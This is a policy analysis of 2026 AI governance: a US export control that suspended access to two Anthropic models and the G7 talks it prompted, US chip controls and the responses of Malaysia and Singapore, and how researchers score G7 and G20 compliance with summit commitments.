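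The G7 has never published the "narrow set", so outsiders have no good way to settle the argument. Each member decides for itself what counts as narrow, and in June 2026 the United States went well beyond what most people would call narrow. A common list would let other governments check whether members were restricting only what they had said they would.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On the evening of Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. The two models have the same underlying abilities. Anthropic had just released Fable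 5 to the public with extra safeguards, and offered Mythos 5 to a much smaller group with some of those safeguards removed.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under American export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology within the country can count as an export, known as a "deemed export".

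That made it very difficult to block only the users the order covered. If a Chicago bank had built Fable 5 into a tool for checking its software, and a Canadian programmer used the tool, Anthropic would receive a request from the bank and not know who typed it. The company decided it could not separate permitted users from forbidden ones, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

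The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The company replied that the examples it had seen were minor and that other public models could do the same things. It also argued that no developer can currently make safeguards that nobody will ever get around, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

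The British government's AI Security Institute was one of the organisations that helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release. British users still lost access along with everybody else, so cooperation on safety research did not protect Britain from the export control.

### The talks on "trusted partners"

At Evian, the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. The Trump administration refused, according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic's most advanced* (2026), citing a New York Post report. An unnamed American official said that exempting another country would be "completely illogical", because the purpose was to protect American technology.

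At the summit's opening dinner, other delegates talked to US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about a broader idea, which was to let a limited number of "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Reuters' diplomatic sources said that the partners could be countries or companies. If Italy were a trusted partner, its government might be able to decide which Italian hospitals and banks used a model, whereas if only companies could qualify, Washington could admit one Italian bank and still refuse the Italian government.

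President Emmanuel Macron then led talks on the idea with leaders and technology executives on 17 June, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Macron agreed with Washington that authoritarian regimes should not obtain frontier models. But at his closing press conference, he said the answer "cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies".

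The leaders adopted no text on access to models. One of Reuters' sources had said the day before that nobody expected a statement on it, so the members were probably not close to agreeing on one. Diplomats quoted by The National called the talks "delicate and evolving".

### How the control ended

The US government restored access for Americans first, letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies in late June, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June the government lifted the control entirely, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

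Lutnick set out the terms in a letter to Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had agreed to actively look for security risks and address them, work with the US government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. The Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

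Anthropic also said it would give federal authorities new models to test before release. It planned a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating the severity of methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. Such a scale might have helped in June, when the company and the government disagreed about whether the same kind of evidence justified withdrawing the model. Anthropic hoped the arrangement could become a template for global coordination, but its commitments in Lutnick's letter are to the United States and no other G7 government.

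### Did a trusted-partners scheme ever exist?

There is no public sign that the G7 created one. The United States has a programme of that name, but it is for companies and grew out of the 2 June executive order on frontier models, which came ten days before the directive. Under that order, developers can offer a model to the US government for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.

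In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished copy of CNBC's report. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* later described membership of the access programme as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, although its rules remained unclear to outsiders.

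In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls the government's unpublished framework for frontier models "voluntary" in name only. For the other G7 members, the most important unknown is whether the framework lets a developer share a model with a foreign government. This was still unresolved in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. A European bank might be admitted as a company, but that would be Washington's decision about one bank, not the standing arrangement between allies that delegates discussed at Evian.

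### Security, dependence and the law

The American security case rests mostly on the risk of cyberattacks. A model that is very good at finding software flaws can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them, and US officials feared that military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere would use the models for attacks. On the day the control ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Exempting allies would have reopened many of the accounts that a hostile agency could steal or rent. If officials believed that the safeguards had failed, keeping the models off the market while they investigated was a defensible precaution.

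However, a rule based on nationality fits that concern badly, because someone who knows how to get around a safeguard can do it from the United States as easily as from abroad. The order makes more sense as the quickest legal tool for taking the models off the market. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

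The allies pointed out that European banks and power companies face the same attackers as American ones. But no European bank had access to Mythos at the time of the summit, and the EU was still asking for access so it could study the risks. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the leaders that access was in their "mutual interest", because American and European financial systems are connected. An attack that brings down a large bank in Frankfurt would soon cause losses in New York.

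Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off a model a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to build its own models. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with Washington but also admitted that Europe had to catch up. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* compares the dilemma to the one over chips: a ban protects American technology for a while, but gives allies a reason to find suppliers that Washington cannot switch off.

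The allies' argument is more convincing for banks, hospitals and security agencies than for the general public. A limited arrangement for such institutions would have met much of their need at fairly small risk. Washington accepted that reasoning for more than 100 American organisations in June, which makes its refusal to consider any such arrangement for its allies harder to defend.

The order's legal basis was also uncertain, partly because the government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act as the most likely authority. The act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for exports that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Just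 Security finds nothing new in the method but calls the order's breadth unprecedented, since it covered every foreigner in the world. It is also a stretch to treat ordinary users of a commercial chatbot as a possible part of a weapons programme.

An earlier Just Security article on the executive order of 2 June argues that the government could not lawfully have made the review of models compulsory without authority from a statute, and the order did not invoke one. The directive to Anthropic may still have been lawful, because the export control act is a statute. But the argument raises the suspicion that the government used export law to get a power over domestic releases that Congress had not given it. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set out in law.

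Some observers suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and Trump had called the company "woke". Two weeks later, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. That makes it less likely that a grudge against Anthropic was the whole explanation, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the order was "arbitrary", the word leaders at Evian used for bad export restrictions. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based".

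### When the strongest member acts alone

The other six countries had no formal means of stopping the order. A G7 text cannot overrule an American licensing decision, and the United States could have blocked any sentence that criticised that decision. The order did not clearly break an earlier promise either, because the Hiroshima wording leaves action on exports to "the circumstances of each country" and none of the summit texts requires a member to warn the others before imposing a control.

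At the summit, within days of the order, the allies could argue their case in person to Lutnick, whose department had sent the letter, and to Amodei, whose company had received it. Their pressure may have helped to shorten the ban. But the known terms of its withdrawal concern only Anthropic's security promises, and the US government restored access for American organisations first.

The allies had much less bargaining power over models than they have over chips. The United States needs the Dutch and Japanese governments to keep chipmaking machines from China, but it needed nobody's cooperation to switch off a model that an American company runs. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, describes power over new models as moving from the companies to the US government, and does not include other governments in that shift.

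A modest G7 agreement could still have helped both sides. Members could have promised to give one another notice before restricting a model, or to keep it running for hospitals and banks while they investigated a flaw. Neither promise would have required the United States to give up its veto over exports. If Lutnick reimposes the control on Anthropic without a promise of notice in place, the other G7 governments may again learn of it from the company's website.

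## How have ASEAN and its members dealt with controls on AI chips?

Southeast Asian governments have mostly dealt with American chip controls individually. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips leaving the country. Singapore has prosecuted people accused of lying about where servers were going. Both governments have raised their concerns about the latest US rule directly with Washington. That rule, which names four ASEAN members, took effect on 19 November 2026, two days after ASEAN's leaders ended their summit in Manila.

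### Data centres, trade and diversion

US export controls have kept most of the best AI chips out of China since 2022. Chinese companies responded by renting computing power in Southeast Asia, where data centres could legally own the same chips. Many of these data centres are in Malaysia, especially in the state of Johor, across the strait from Singapore.

Data centres made up 0.4 percent of Malaysia's approved investment in 2021, or RM1.25 billion, according to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent, or RM123.5 billion, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The government has approved 117 data centre projects that could draw about 23,500 megawatts in total, but many are still under construction. Teoh cites industry estimates that about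 half of the country's 1,400 megawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. The 1,400 megawatts presumably covers only data centres that are already running.

Singapore matters more as a trading centre. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, says that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go on to another country, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026). In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for almost a fifth of its sales, but shipments there made up less than 2 percent of its sales. This is normal for a place where many multinational companies have their regional offices, but billing in one country and shipping to another makes it easier to hide where the chips end up.

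A Chinese company could get access to restricted chips in Southeast Asia if someone smuggled them to China, which was illegal under American rules, or if it rented them where they were, which was generally legal. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export.

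Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). Some exporters came to doubt this after Washington stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, so BIS (2026) issued guidance on 31 May confirming that the requirement still applied. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Johor therefore needed American permission to buy these chips, but could rent them from a Malaysian company without it.

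The best-known case of suspected smuggling involves Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Megaspeed reportedly made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The company denies the allegations. On 24 November the United States put it and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on its trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" of diversion, a lower standard than proof that diversion happened.

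### What Malaysia and Singapore did themselves

Malaysia requires a permit for American AI chips leaving the country, including those only passing through. This helps against the simplest kind of diversion. If a trader tries to send Nvidia servers from Johor to Hong Kong without a permit, customs officers can stop the shipment.

The rule does much less to control what happens to chips inside Malaysia. The country does not require a licence to import AI chips, and data centres do not have to tell the government who their end users are. Nvidia requires more of its cloud partners than the Malaysian government does. According to Teoh, these partners must give Nvidia some information about their customers and limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services. The export permit also has no effect on remote access, because the chips stay in Malaysia.

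The Megaspeed affair showed how little the authorities knew. On 10 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later his ministry said that it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country. By 18 November Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix. After the United States blacklisted the seven entities, the ministry had data centre operators told not to host or serve them. Johari has also said that Malaysia is considering a law to let the government monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

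Singapore has relied on ordinary criminal law. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of deceiving suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. The transactions were worth about US$390 million. The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia, and investigators had to determine whether that was their final destination. Singapore does not generally enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but lying to a supplier in Singapore is a crime there whatever the goods are. Because this approach depends on deception, it cannot be used against a company that openly rents chips to a Chinese customer.

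Singapore's authorities said on 12 November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts during a 2025 investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed. The complaint deserves some weight because the best evidence about a chip's original sale is often in the United States, with the manufacturer and the exporter.

Malaysia also promised, in a trade agreement with the United States, to align itself with unilateral American export controls and to keep its companies from "backfilling", which means selling a restricted buyer what American companies no longer can. Anwar Ibrahim, Malaysia's prime minister, and Donald Trump signed the agreement in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025. Its terms go much further than anything in an ASEAN text, and further than the G7's loose promise to align its members' controls.

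It is unclear whether the agreement binds Malaysia today. Anwar told parliament on 1 December that an American condition on chips was "subject to the existing agreements", but he did not name them in the reported remarks, and he said negotiations were continuing. If the alignment clause is in force, Malaysia has little freedom to choose which American controls it accepts.

### The American rule of November 2026

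The rule has two main licence requirements, one based on where the chips are going and the other on who will use them.

Under the first, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The American government describes these as countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). Exporters don't need a licence for qualifying buyers and users whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States, but they must report these transactions, which Stan says they must do monthly.

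The second requirement applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for individual chips, added up across all the chips involved. Myanmar is under an American arms embargo, so a Myanmar company renting chips in Thailand would fall under this rule.

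Johnson describes the rule as restricting sales to data centres in embargoed countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule applies based on where the customer has its headquarters, regardless of where the data centre is.

Several provisions make the second requirement harder to avoid:

- **Linked sites.** BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot simply divide a Chinese customer's chips between two buildings.
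- **Changes of use.** An operator that bought chips for permitted customers may need a licence before it turns them over to a Chinese one, even if it had no part in the original export.
- **Chips inside other products.** BIS usually ignores small amounts of American content in foreign-made goods, but here it does not.

Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Some shipments already on their way get a separate 30-day allowance. Recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt.

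The same document tightens checks on factories that make or package chips for designers in certain countries, and restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries that the United States considers a security concern. It also withdraws the Diffusion Rule, ending a control that BIS had never enforced on the weights of some AI models. Stan reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence rules, and that the United States could blacklist companies or other entities.

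BIS put the rule into force before inviting comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Governments in the region had no formal chance to comment on a draft, although they can still ask for changes. Operators also face some legal uncertainty about their earlier arrangements with Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether those arrangements were lawful.

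### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese customer

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company in Johor orders 2,000 Nvidia H200 chips. It plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese internet company that wants to train a language model, and the rest to banks in Kuala Lumpur.

The exporter needs a licence for all 2,000 chips because they are going to Malaysia and the buyer is not American. It would need one even if every customer were a Malaysian bank.

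Next, the exporter has to consider the Chinese customer. One H200 scores 15,832, so 1,000 of them provide about 15.8 million units of processing performance. That is above the limit of 12 million, so the second requirement also applies. 758 chips are enough to pass the limit. Servers holding 758 H200s draw about one megawatt at full power, so a customer large enough to train its own frontier model would far exceed it.

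Keeping to Nvidia's 49 percent limit would not help. If the company rented 980 of its 2,000 chips to Chinese customers, those customers would still have about 15.5 million units.

The table shows how the answer changes with the owner and the customer. In each case the chips are new H200s bound for Malaysia.

| Owner of the data centre | Customer | Licence because of the destination? | Licence because of the customer? |
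|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian | Malaysian banks only | Yes | No |
| Malaysian | Chinese firm renting 700 chips | Yes | No, about 11.1 million units |
| Malaysian | Chinese firm training a model on 1,000 chips | Yes | Yes, about 15.8 million units |
| Malaysian | Chinese online shop running recommendations on 1,000 chips | Yes | Probably not, if the exemption applies |
| American | Chinese firm training a model on 1,000 chips | No, but the exporter reports the sale | Yes |

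If the Malaysian company gets its licences on the basis that all its customers are local, and signs a contract with the Chinese firm a year later, it must apply again before it provides the computing power. BIS can approve any of these applications, but the exporter has to find out who owns the customer, and the bank financing the building has to guess what BIS will decide.

### What governments said

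BIS dated its announcement 15 November, the day the Manila summit opened, and filed the rule the next day. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, responded on 16 November at a conference in San Francisco. She said Singapore would not condone companies using the country to break foreign laws, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). Ng's *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (2026) reported that Singapore also wanted "trusted access" to the chips for legitimate businesses.

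In Manila on 17 November, Wong offered to help the United States check how companies use AI chips in Singapore and promised to act firmly against circumvention, according to Tham's *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (2026). He thought Singapore could manage the impact of tighter rules. By the next morning, the two governments had agreed only to keep discussing arrangements for continued access to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). Singapore remains on the list of five countries.

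A week later, Wong said the two governments were working on a mechanism to help American authorities enforce their controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia chip investigations* (2026). Wong Pei Ting's *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026) reported that Singapore was also checking end users and documents in its own investigation of Megaspeed.

Malaysia first told its companies to comply. Johari said on 18 November that data centre operators should follow the American rules, which he said would give investors "clear direction", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). But he also said that day that Malaysia was asking American officials to explain the licensing requirements and how they affect data centres that serve third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on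 AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

Anwar told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not extend them to companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said Malaysia had put this position to Trump in Manila, and to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer.

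Anwar's account of the American condition does not match the rule as the law firms describe it. He said that chips American companies produce in Malaysia could be exported only to the United States, but the rule covers chips going into Malaysia and the customers who use them there. He may have had another demand from the trade talks in mind, or he may have confused the two. He also described a restriction on American companies, whereas the rule's first requirement exempts American buyers and applies to everyone else.

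Neither Singapore's offer to help with checks nor Malaysia's limit was an ASEAN position. It is less clear whether the leaders discussed the rule together in Manila. They had the crisis in the Middle East, their own regional conflicts and Trump's trade war to deal with, according to The Star's *'Trump coming' Trade war in focus at Asean summit* (2026). The rule was also announced on the opening day, too late for the usual drafting of summit texts.

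### Is the rule justified?

The American argument for controlling remote access to chips is hard to answer if one accepts the reason for controlling shipments. A Chinese company that is denied 10,000 advanced chips in Shanghai because it could train a powerful model on them could train much the same model on 10,000 rented chips in Johor. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the aim is to bring remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. The old position dated from 2009, when nobody was renting data centres to train such models.

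The licence requirement for the five countries is based on a different argument, that local governments cannot tell Washington where the chips are or who is using them. Malaysia's rules support that argument because they do not require operators to disclose their end users. Singapore has a better record of investigating, but its known investigations began after the goods had moved. A licence application requires the buyer to explain its purchase before the chips leave the factory.

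The objections are strongest where the rule affects buyers with no connection to China. A Malaysian hospital group that buys chips for its own use now has to wait for a decision in Washington, while an American cloud company nearby does not. The exemption has a security purpose, because American authorities can inspect and punish an American company more easily. But it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in four of Southeast Asia's largest markets, and a customer in a hurry has good reason to choose the American supplier.

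Washington's willingness to license chip sales to China weakens its case further. BIS's conditions for licensing H200 sales there, published in the Federal Register, require the Chinese buyer to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. If screening is good enough for some buyers in China, Malaysian operators can fairly ask for a similar arrangement. The US would presumably reply that they can get one by applying for a licence.

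Governments in the region have also complained about a lack of evidence. Johari said on 18 November that Malaysia had received no evidence that data centre tenants had re-exported chips in breach of American rules. That is a reasonable objection to accusing a particular company, but it is less convincing against the rule as a whole, because Malaysia did not collect the information that would have shown whether chips were leaving or who was renting them.

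The economic cost is already visible, though the worst estimates come from people with money at stake. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stopped even before the rule came out, and that they expected delays of up to six months. A former project manager based in Shanghai told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The manager also said that operators may have reserved much more electricity than they needed, to lock in the price before Chinese demand arrived, so some of the lost capacity might never have been built. Data centres that mainly run social media and online shops should be less affected, especially if the exemption for recommendation systems covers their work.

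### Why the response has been mainly national

Unequal stakes partly explain how ASEAN and its members have dealt with the controls. The licence requirement for particular destinations names only four of ASEAN's eleven members, and those four have different problems. Malaysia could lose tenants for about half of its data centre capacity. Singapore mostly handles chips on their way elsewhere, so it can offer inspections and accept the rule with fairly little difficulty. But unequal stakes cannot be the whole explanation, because ASEAN members with very different economies signed DEFA.

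Competition for investment probably matters more, because each government wants an exemption for its own country. The United Arab Emirates got one by negotiating alone. In July 2026 BIS (2026) gave the Emirati government and approved companies licence-free access to advanced chips, following a bilateral agreement on AI from May 2025. If Singapore won similar terms, investors would have a reason to choose it over Johor, at least for projects it has enough land and electricity to host. Each government therefore has a reason to present itself to Washington as the most reliable partner, and a joint complaint would make that harder. There is no direct evidence that anyone blocked a joint text for this reason, but Singapore's search for "trusted access" fits the explanation well.

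The principle of non-interference only partly explains how ASEAN has dealt with chip controls, since ASEAN could criticise an American rule without interfering in any member's affairs. The principle would be an obstacle if ASEAN tried to make members inspect data centres or disclose who rents them, because some governments would see this as outside supervision. Even so, Malaysia says it is working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling, so two neighbours can cooperate on this when both agree.

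ASEAN members' dependence on both the United States and China limits what any joint text could say. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with around RM38 billion each. The chips in Malaysia's AI data centres are mostly American, and many of the customers are Chinese. Anwar is trying to keep ties with both countries by letting Washington set conditions for its own companies while leaving China free to invest. Other members have different ties to the two powers and would strike a different balance. A text they could all accept would probably call for open trade and respect for national laws, which would not help a data centre operator in Johor decide whether to sign a contract.

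The United States has little reason to prefer a regional negotiation either. By negotiating with countries separately, it can offer one easier access to chips and threaten another with penalties, and each has to weigh its offer without knowing what its neighbours will get. Friendly relations with the United States do not guarantee an exemption from the controls. Singapore, for example, has belonged to the US-led Pax Silica since it began but still needs licences for the chips.

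ASEAN could help without taking a side on American policy. For example, its members could agree on a common form for declaring who uses a data centre's AI chips, and let national authorities keep the answers. Operators with sites in several countries would use the same form in each, and governments would have evidence to show BIS when they asked for easier terms. Malaysia is already considering a monitoring law, and Singapore is working on checks with the United States. If they design these separately, a shared form will be harder to introduce later.

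## Do governments and companies do what was agreed?

Governments score fairly well on the G7 and G20 promises that researchers at the University of Toronto check, including those on AI. But the AI promises in the researchers' latest reports were about getting people to use the technology, and none concerned safety research or export controls. Under the G7's Hiroshima process, companies describe their own practices to the OECD, which does not certify what they write. There is too little evidence on ASEAN to conclude much.

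### How researchers score governments

The G7 Research Group has scored compliance with summit promises every year since 1996. Its sister team, the G20 Research Group, began after the first G20 leaders' summit in 2008 and uses the same method. Volunteers, including students, do the scoring using public documents and news reports.

The researchers first break a summit text into separate commitments. According to the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), a commitment must bind the members themselves to some future action and be precise enough to check. Verbs such as "agree", "pledge" and "will" usually signal a commitment, while "welcome", "urge" and "call on" usually do not. One sentence can contain several commitments. For example, a promise to cut energy imports through conservation and through new sources of energy counts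 as two.

This rule leaves out much of what leaders ask of companies. At Evian, for example, the G7 leaders "called on" chatbot providers to build in protective settings for children. G7 governments do not control those providers, so the sentence would normally not count as a commitment. Even when a promise concerns companies, the researchers score what governments did about it. The manual has a separate term, "second-order compliance", for the responses of companies and other private actors to a summit text, but these do not count towards the scores.

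A summit produces too many commitments to check them all, so the researchers choose a sample. The G7 team took 20 of the 148 commitments made at Kananaskis in 2025, and the G20 team took 13 of the 174 made at Rio in 2024. Both teams try to represent the whole agenda, although the manual also lets them consider how easy it is to find information.

For each commitment, a member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. The researchers average the members' scores and convert the average, S, to a percentage, P, using the formula P = 50 × (S + 1), so +1 becomes 100 percent, 0 becomes 50 percent and −1 becomes 0 percent.

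One of the Kananaskis commitments was to "sustain investments" in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI, including by supporting access to computing power. The table shows how members scored in two reports by van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026). The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* covers the period to 28 December 2025, and the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* runs to 1 June 2026.

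| | Canada | France | Germany | Italy | Japan | UK | US | EU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +0.50 |
| Final | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +0.75 |

The eight scores in the final report add up to 6, an average of +0.75. The formula gives 50 × 1.75, or 87.5, which the report rounds to 88 percent. That figure reflects full marks for six members and half marks for two. It is not the share of promised investments that governments made, since they never promised an amount. The interim figure was 75 percent, and the whole improvement came from France and Germany.

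Governments could point to programmes. In its own account of the commitment, the G7 lists a Canadian plan to spend $174 million over three years, partly on helping small firms adopt AI. *From commitments to coordination* (Marconi, 2026) adds a German "living lab" where small firms can try out trustworthy AI and a French guarantee fund of €24 million that reduces the risk of investing in it.

### The latest scores

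| Commitments | Number scored | Average |
|---|---|---|
| G7, Kananaskis 2025: all subjects | 20 | 80% |
| G7, Kananaskis 2025: digital, including AI | 6 | 91% |
| G7, Kananaskis 2025: AI only | 2 | 88% |
| G20, Rio 2024: all subjects | 13 | 70% |
| G20, Rio 2024: digital | 1 | 79% |
| G20, Rio 2024: AI only | 0 | None |

The second AI commitment from Kananaskis was to use AI in energy systems and supply chains. The other digital commitments were about quantum technology and closing digital divides with poorer countries. The fourteen commitments on other subjects averaged 76 percent, so governments did noticeably better on the digital ones.

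The G20's only digital commitment in the sample was to work with online platforms on transparency and responsibility. *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) gave thirteen of the twenty-one members full marks for it, including China, India and the EU. Of the 33 commitments in the two reports, the closest to the chip trade is a G20 promise to support clean energy supply chains, which mentions semiconductors. It scored 93 percent, but a government could earn full marks without changing any export licences.

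The G7's record on digital commitments looks more ordinary over a longer period. Nancy Scott, legal adviser to the G7 Research Group, puts average compliance with 22 digital commitments at 74 percent, compared with 78 percent for all subjects. Her digital average seems a little low, because 2019 is the only year she scores below 75 percent, so the two averages may be about the same.

The G7's overall compliance has fallen recently, from 96 percent on its 2023 Hiroshima commitments to 92 percent on those from Apulia and 80 percent on those from Kananaskis. Members also differ a lot. On the Kananaskis commitments, the EU scored 95 percent, Canada 93 percent and Japan 65 percent.

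A change of government can quickly undo a promise. President Biden accepted the Apulia commitments in June 2024, and Donald Trump took office the following January. The G7 Research Group scored American compliance with them at 95 percent in its interim report and 75 percent in its final one. On the G20's Rio commitments, which Biden had also accepted, the United States scored 27 percent, the lowest of any member. Kirton points out that Trump was president for most of that period. The scoring method can therefore detect when a government turns against what its predecessor signed, which is evidence in the method's favor, but such reversals also threaten any AI agreement that depends on summit texts alone.

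### Would governments have acted anyway?

The most serious objection to the scores is that they do not measure whether a summit changed anything. The Global Governance Program does not require proof that a government acted because of a commitment, so a government can get credit for fulfilling one by chance. Action before the summit generally does not count, but a member that had already done everything the commitment required gets full marks as long as it does not reverse course.

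AI spending shows how hard it is to tell whether a G7 agreement changed what governments did. Marconi includes the EU's InvestAI initiative, which aims to mobilise €200 billion, in an account of progress since the Kananaskis summit. But the European Commission announced InvestAI in February 2025, four months before the summit. The G7's own account covers "existing and planned" investments that align with what the leaders agreed. Most rich countries, in the G7 or not, were already funding AI programmes in 2025. A better test would compare G7 members with similar countries outside the group, such as Australia and South Korea, and look for spending that rose only in the G7.

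The promise may still have had some effect. A ministry could have used the leaders' words to prevent a cut to its AI budget, but the scores would not distinguish a programme saved this way from one that was never in danger.

Critics can also object that governments score well by making easy promises. Kirton has tested a version of this by sorting commitments by their verbs. Promises to "adopt", "promote" or "implement" something count as ambitious because members have to do more than before, while promises to "sustain" or "continue" something count as unambitious. In the interim results for Kananaskis, the ambitious commitments averaged 78 percent and the unambitious ones about 70 percent. The manual lists the unambitious ones at 35 percent because Kirton halved their score as a penalty for low ambition.

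Ambitious promises therefore did slightly better, contrary to what the critics would expect. However, a promise's verb is a poor guide to how hard it is to keep. Leaders promised to "promote" public and private investment in quantum technology, which counts as ambitious, but almost any grant to a quantum laboratory does that, and every member got full marks. They also promised to "develop a roadmap" for critical minerals markets, which counts as unambitious, but requires them to produce a roadmap that meets set criteria. That commitment scored 31 percent, the lowest of the twenty, and no member got full marks.

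The leaders' main request on frontier models at Evian was for finance ministers to "further discuss" AI. This should be very easy to fulfil, because attending a meeting counts as a compliant action under the manual. The ministers' talks in Bangkok in October would probably be enough.

Export controls raise the reverse difficulty, because a government may keep its promise without leaving public evidence. At Evian, G7 leaders promised to exchange views on "technology leakage", which officials would presumably do in private. Under the manual, analysts record −1 if they search every available source and find no evidence. A government could therefore give its allies a detailed warning about a chip smuggler and still be scored as if it had done nothing.

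### What companies tell the OECD

The Hiroshima code asks companies rather than governments to act, so the Toronto scores are of little use in judging it. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor whether organisations apply the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), which the British government published. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations from ten countries and opened it to everyone on 7 February 2025.

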